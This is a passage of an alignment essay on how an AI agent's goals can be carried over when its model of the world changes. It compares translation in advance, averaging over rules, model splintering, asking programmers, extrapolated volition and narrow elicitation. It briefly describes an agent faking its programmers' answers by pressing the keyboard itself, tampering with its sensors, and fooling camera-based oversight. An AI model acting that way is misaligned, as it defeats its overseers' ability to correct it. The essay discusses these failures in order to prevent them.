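The argument from the three premises supports only the weak conclusion, because all four rules can give the agent the same goal when the atoms in a diamond turn out to have nuclei. The example of warmth supports the strong conclusion, because an agent can always drop a value instead of rebinding it, however obvious the translation seems. Even translating "carbon" as "atoms with six protons" depends on the norm that a thing's value should pass to whatever it consists of.

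The strong conclusion seems true, but it leaves designers very little to decide in easy cases. Hardly anyone who wants diamonds would stop wanting them after learning about protons, and a single default covers all such cases. The default is less reliable when a category splits. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who had valued both the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as "warmth". By default, both remain valuable when they turn out to be physically different. But the discovery might also change how people feel about one of them, and it would be hard to call that a mistake.

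The weak conclusion relies on the word "contested", which is hard to define. If a translation is contested whenever some map $\phi$ disagrees with it, then every translation is contested, because a suitable $\phi$ can turn any goal into any other. The definition must therefore consider only maps that someone has a reason to use. Most people would readily exclude the map that turns diamond into diaglass, but not the one that includes chimpanzees among persons. This difference reflects what people care about as well as how they use words.

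Programmers might have the agent start with the cases everyone accepts, such as carbon-12 or human beings, and leave out the contested ones until somebody has decided about them. This seems harmless for carbon-14, since nobody suffers if the agent makes its diamonds from ordinary carbon in the meantime. But if the agent leaves out chimpanzees, it gives their suffering no weight until somebody decides.

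## Whether the rule must be specified in advance

Programmers can postpone the decision about chimpanzees, but they must write an instruction for handling the undecided case before they switch the agent on. The instruction could be to disregard chimpanzees until somebody decides about them, to stop and ask, or to work out what people would say if they knew more. What else the programmers must settle at the start depends on the method they choose.

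### Translating the goal in advance

The simplest method is to give the agent a single rule of reference and let it apply the rule whenever its model changes. But each rule considered so far has at least one case where it gives a result the agent's programmers might reject, and they may discover this only when the agent reaches such a case.

De Blanc suggests finishing the translation before the agent runs. The agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies, which the programmers might describe concisely as a family with a few adjustable parameters. They would write a utility function for one member of the family, and an algorithm would translate it to all the others. If $P(m)$ is the probability of model $m$ and $\phi_m$ translates its states, the agent maximises

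$$EU(a) = \sum_m P(m) \sum_s P(s \mid a, m)\,(U \circ \phi_m)(s)$$

For the agent in the corridor, the family might contain corridors of every length from two squares to a thousand, with the right end of each translated as the right end of the original. When the agent discovers a fifth square, it only moves probability from one member of the family to another, which is ordinary learning, so it faces no ontological crisis. The programmers can also check a sample of the translations beforehand and correct any they dislike.

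This fails if the truth lies outside the family. Suppose the corridor is really a loop and has no right end. If the family contains no loops, the agent will believe in whichever straight corridor best fits its observations, much as AIXI-atomic explained quantum experiments by positing a giant computer made of classical atoms. A larger family makes this less likely, but it contains more translations than anyone can check. The family of all computer programs would include the loop, but nobody knows how to find a corridor in an arbitrary program.

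### Averaging over rules

Programmers who can't decide between rules could give each rule $r$ a probability $p_r$ and have the agent choose the action with the highest average:

$$\sum_r p_r\, EU_r(a)$$

The average is only meaningful if the rules share a scale, so that one unit of utility is worth the same under each of them. Take the agent that can relieve the pain of either ten humans or a thousand chimpanzees. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the rule that counts chimpanzees as persons. Here are its average scores on two possible scales:

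| Scale | Treat the humans | Treat the chimpanzees | It treats the chimpanzees if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of persons helped | $10$ | $1000p$ | $p > 0.01$ |
| Fraction of the best score available under each rule | $1 - 0.99p$ | $p$ | $p > 0.503$ |

If $p$ is 0.1, the agent treats the chimpanzees if it uses one scale and the humans if it uses the other. The old utility function seems to support counting persons, because it counted persons before. But its designers chose that unit while assuming that all persons were human, so they never considered whether helping one human should be worth the same under both rules.

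Keeping the old unit also gives a lot of influence to rules that count more things as diamond. Suppose the diamond agent can either make diamond from ordinary carbon or convert the atmosphere into a thousand times as much carbon-14 diamond. It will convert the atmosphere if it assigns a probability of more than 0.1% to the rule that counts carbon-14.

When an agent averages over rules of reference, a rule under which a term refers to nothing has no effect on the agent's choices, just as worlds of quarks had no effect on the choices of the agent that wanted basic carbon atoms. An agent that is 99% sure that "ancestors" refers to nothing, and 1% sure that it refers to the neighbours, will devote itself entirely to the neighbours.

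A more cautious agent could choose the action whose lowest score under any rule is highest. In the medical example, treating the humans scores 10 under both rules, while treating the chimpanzees might score 0, so the agent treats the humans. But this method also needs a common scale. If we add 20 to every score under the rule that excludes chimpanzees, that rule still ranks the actions the same way, but the lowest scores become 10 for treating the humans and 20 for treating the chimpanzees, so the agent treats the chimpanzees instead.

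The programmers also have to say what the probabilities are about. If they are about what the designers want, the agent can use the designers' answers to questions as evidence to learn which rule to use. If no fact makes one rule correct, the probabilities are only weights, and the programmers have already made the decision by choosing them.

### Noticing when a goal splinters

Programmers could have the agent notice when a change of model makes its goal ambiguous, instead of covering every case in advance. Stuart Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, calls such a change model splintering. He describes a model as $M = \{F, E, Q\}$, where $F$ is a set of features, such as pressure and temperature, $E$ is the set of environments in which the model works, and $Q$ predicts some features from others. A new model refines the old one if it covers at least the same environments and does better, for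 example by predicting more accurately.

A map $q$ sends environments in the new model to environments in the old one. If $R$ is the old reward function, a new function $R^*$ is a refactoring of it if

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every environment $e$ that $q$ covers. This has the same form as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$. But the new model may also contain environments with no counterpart in the old one, and there the equation doesn't restrict $R^*$ at all. The reward function splinters if it has two natural refactorings that give noticeably different rewards somewhere in the new model.

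In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent is rewarded for the number of red objects. All the red objects in its training are smooth cubes, and all the blue ones are furry eggs. Once the agent's model includes texture, "count the red objects" and "count the smooth objects" are both refactorings of its reward. Both give the same result until the agent meets a red object with fur. It can then ask which reward people meant, or act more cautiously until it finds out.

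Armstrong points out that the agent can miss a splintering if it changes its model in small steps. Suppose it first moves to a larger world but still records only colour, so its goal is to count red objects. Later it starts recording shape too, and keeps counting red objects. Neither step seems to involve a choice. If the agent had rechecked its training examples, it would have seen that the goal could equally well have been to count cubes.

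The word "natural" excludes contrived refactorings such as "count the red objects except this one", much as the naturalness rule excluded diaglass. So the programmers still need a standard of naturalness and must say how large a disagreement matters. But they don't need a rule that works in every possible universe. For example, Armstrong argues that we needn't work out the ethics of creating a race of willing slaves if we never encounter or build one.

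In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum and much smaller changes in circumstances at the other. He says there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture of the two.

### Asking the programmers

If a concept can be extended in several ways, the agent could ask the programmers which one to use whenever the choice would change its plans. The programmers then wouldn't need to think of carbon-14 beforehand.

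Asking the programmers can reveal a settled preference, but Armstrong points out that when the preference is underdefined, the agent also needs some way to resolve the ambiguity. An answer that changes with the wording of the question might be one sign that a preference is underdefined. Programmers might say yes to "Do heavier atoms of carbon count as carbon?" and no to "May I turn the atmosphere into radioactive diamond?", even though the agent would treat a yes to either as permission for the same plan.

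The agent also has to find the programmers. If its description of them no longer fits anything in its model, it should ask them what "programmer" refers to, but it can't find them until it knows the answer. Telling it to ask a supervisor in such cases leads to the same problem, because it would then need to know what "supervisor" refers to.

The regress can stop if the agent can reach the programmers without knowing what they are made of. It could display the question on a screen in their office and wait for someone to type an answer. The screen and keyboard are part of its motors and sensors, which usually stay the same when its model changes. But an agent that accepts anything typed on the keyboard could press the keys itself, which is the same problem as holding a match under the thermometer.

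The programmers therefore have to specify what counts as their answer. They might require that one of them typed it, understood the question and wasn't under pressure. These conditions need interpreting too, but the agent could limit itself to answers that meet them under every plausible interpretation. It would then ignore some genuine answers, which does little harm as long as it can wait. It would also need instructions on what to do when the programmers disagree and whom to ask after they retire or die.

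### What people would want on reflection

De Blanc recommends finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, because the answer might help in building agents that maximise human values. An agent could infer a rule from what people do. But people don't always follow a single rule, as with the names of gemstones, and some of their reinterpretations may be mistakes that they wouldn't want a machine to repeat.

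Extrapolated volition is meant to correct such mistakes by asking what people would want if they knew all the facts. Arbital's essay on rescuing the utility function offers a rough test: what would you have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that you should be upset about it? People who had always known that heat is moving particles would probably have valued warmth anyway. The test is less helpful for carbon-14, because people who had always known about isotopes could have grown up with either convention.

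The programmers also have to decide how to extrapolate. The essay describes three ways to treat people's explicit moral theories:

- Keep them, except where this would be an enormous stretch.
- Be suspicious of any that people reached by fragile reasoning, even if they would be easy to keep.
- Discard them all and start again from people's feelings and intuitions.

Each method is consistent on its own terms, and which one we would find acceptable may depend on the results. Starting again from feelings might produce something selfish and angry, while keeping the theories might produce a mess of contradictory claims. Nobody has the computing power to find out yet. The essay therefore considers letting one person look at the results and reject a method that produces something horrifying, which would take only one bit of information. It also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might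 have been horrified by how little the future would value a glorious death in battle, and so might have rejected the outcome that we consider right.

A single bit can only choose between two methods, so somebody would still have to pick the two methods and the person.

### Questions with undisputed answers

Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid most of these choices by limiting the questions the reporter has to answer. In narrow elicitation, a question must already mean something to the person asking, and the right answer must be one that would be clear to someone who understood what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

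They think this might be enough to use a powerful AI safely. If the AI is meant to keep people alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether they are alive. The AI can avoid all futures like this without knowing exactly where life ends.

The most important questions are about why things look normal. If someone appears safe on camera, we assume that a working camera recorded them living an ordinary life. The same footage could also come from a moving picture in front of the lens, a lifelike automaton, or a person whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe the others and may even attribute what we see to chance.

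Christiano and colleagues use several borderline cases to show what they expect:

- **A chair:** Someone replaces a chair, piece by piece, with parts chosen to look identical. It may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it is clearly false that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.
- **A strawberry:** An AI builds a strawberry out of atoms. The reporter needn't decide whether it is really a strawberry. People can ask instead whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.
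- **Miasma:** People who think that miasma causes flu question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because there is something real behind the pattern they have noticed. If a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should say that there was no miasma.

The answers still rely on rules of reference. One answer gives the strawberry's history more weight than its present arrangement of atoms, much as the causal-historical rule would. Another takes "miasma" to refer to whatever plays a certain causal role. Christiano and colleagues accept that the right answer about miasma is a matter of philosophy, and they wouldn't reject a training method for getting that answer wrong.

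With narrow elicitation, the programmers therefore still have to choose a rule, but it only needs to work in clear cases, where the different theories of reference usually give the same answer. They also have to decide which cases are clear. For example, tiny computers controlling someone's neurons would normally be a sign of disaster, but an implant that stops a patient's tremors is also a small computer influencing neurons. The patient is presumably fine because they know about the implant and agreed to it, so a description of the brain alone would not distinguish the two cases.

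### Letting future people decide

Narrow questions can't tell us how good the distant future would be. Christiano and colleagues suggest defining the AI's utility function through a chain of people instead. Someone alive today, $H_0$, uses the reporter to compare possible versions of herself tomorrow. She checks whether each one has eaten and is unhurt, then picks her favourite, $H_1$. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would pick, and so on:

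$$H_0 \to H_1 \to H_2 \to \dots \to H_{\text{limit}}$$

The AI then takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like best. Nobody has to judge more than the next step. Later delegates may understand things that $H_0$ doesn't, and they, rather than today's programmers, can decide whether chimpanzees are persons. Meanwhile, the AI doesn't need to predict their opinions in detail. It mostly has to keep people safe and acquire resources that they can use once they know what they want.

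An action can lead to many possible tomorrows, so $H_0$ has to choose a probability distribution over delegates, and a delegate drawn at random from it makes the next choice. Christiano and colleagues admit that this raises questions about how to combine the delegates' judgments, but they expect to be able to answer those questions. Averaging over delegates requires a common scale, as averaging over rules does.

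Errors can also accumulate. If each day carried a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the chain would have less than a 3% chance of going ten years without one. Christiano and colleagues respond that ordinary life has the same risk, because people's choices today always affect who they become tomorrow.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. The reporter would never have told you that anything was wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the versions of you that would result from watching each of the advertisements that seemed equally harmless beforehand. If nearly all the others dislike paperclips, the AI should discount the one who likes them.

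However, the unusual version sometimes deserves more weight. Suppose most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, without anyone noticing. An average over all possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions of mad people over those of people breathing normal air. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI give more weight to the conditions that humans are adapted to. This seems sensible, but programmers then can't leave everything to human deliberation, because they have to say which conditions allow people to deliberate properly.

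### Flagging what an answer leaves out

A reporter could also warn people when they reach a borderline case. Call an answer lossy if it leaves out something that would make people refine the concept they were asking about. Let $\Phi$ be the set of translation maps that someone has a reason to use. If every map in $\Phi$ gives the same yes-or-no answer, the reporter gives that answer. Otherwise, it flags the question.

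A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post by Alex Flint and co-authors, similarly proposes that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" when someone asks whether the diamond is safe under a plan that would take it apart molecule by molecule and reassemble it. The AI could then choose a plan for which the answer is a clear yes, and nobody would have to decide whether a reassembled diamond counts as safe.

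The reply to another comment shows why flagging is difficult. In its example, robotic surgery turns someone's dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. If the owner has never heard of mirror-image molecules and asks only whether the dog will be healthy, a plain "yes" is disastrously lossy. But the reporter shouldn't flag an answer merely because the dog has moved or turned around, and it needn't flag a mirror-image diamond, which would be fine. To know which changes to flag, the reporter seems to need some knowledge of what people value in dogs and diamonds.

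Narrow elicitation might catch this case another way, by testing whether the dog looks normal for the usual reason. It doesn't, because something carefully rebuilt the dog during the operation. But the same test would also flag the harmless diamond, and perhaps a lot of useful surgery.

### How far simple examples can reach

Flint and his co-authors suspect that no training method could extend human concepts safely using only a limited set of easy examples. They consider a method that trains a reporter to answer one yes-or-no question and comes with two guarantees, as long as its training examples contain no errors:

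- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
- **Generalisation:** the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set from which its examples came.

Suppose such a method exists. We train a reporter on the easy cases, then add the new cases to which it answers "yes" to the easy set. Because of the safety guarantee, the larger set still contains no errors, so we can train another reporter on it. That reporter will answer at least one more case, and we can repeat the process until none are left. We would then have an oracle for every case, including those in which people would normally have to refine their concepts. People refine concepts partly according to their values, but the original examples were simple questions of fact, so it is hard to see where the information about values could have come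 from. *Implications of automated ontology identification* takes this as a reason to doubt that the method exists, but doesn't claim a formal proof.

One of the commenters' objections is that the process could go on forever without covering every case. Suppose a reporter must judge whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and the easy cases are all short. In each round, it could improve by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would answer new cases every round but never be able to judge a long essay without trailing spaces. Flint and his co-authors accept this objection and suggest requiring each round to solve some share of the remaining cases. If that share were 10%, about 0.5% of the cases would remain after 50 rounds.

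Perfect safety is also unrealistic. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 rounds would be 63%, and the guarantee would no longer apply after the first mistake. Training several reporters and accepting only the answers they all give would help only if they tended to make different mistakes.

Other commenters argue that repetition can't create information that wasn't in the original examples. The post's defenders agree, but point out that the rounds could slowly extract information that was already there. We would still need to know how much information the easy examples contain.

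The most serious objection is about which cases the oracle covers. The formal argument assumes that every case has a true answer. If we exclude borderline cases, the finished oracle can tell us about diamonds in situations too complicated for us to follow without deciding anything about our values. The surprising conclusion that it must decide such questions follows only if we include borderline cases, and then we already had little reason to expect the generalisation guarantee to hold. This objection seems right, and it means the argument isn't a strong objection to narrow elicitation as such. But the mirror-image dog example shows that excluding borderline cases can take knowledge of our values too, and a reporter that can't recognise those cases can't reliably stop when it reaches one.

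### What the programmers have to fix first

| Method | What the programmers must fix | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule | The rule, with any samples, weights or thresholds it needs | The facts it applies to |
| Translation in advance | The family of models and the translation into each | Which model is true |
| Averaging over rules | The list of rules, their starting weights and a common scale | Which rule the designers would prefer, if the weights can change |
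| Asking | When to ask, whom to ask and what counts as their answer | The contested translations |
| Extrapolated volition | Whose wishes to extrapolate, and how | What those people would want |
| Narrow elicitation with delegates | What counts as safe, who may be a delegate and how to combine their judgments | Nearly everything about the long-term future |

All of these methods require the programmers to start with some rule of reference. Asking and narrow elicitation require the least, because they need a rule only for a few terms, such as "programmer", "person" and "safe", and mainly in familiar conditions. The programmers could combine the two by letting the agent act on clear cases and ask about the rest.

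The order in which the rules are settled matters because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If the rule for "carbon" is wrong, an agent that can still identify its programmers can ask them for a better one. But if the rule for "programmer" is wrong, the agent may accept corrections from someone else or wait for an answer from people it can no longer find.
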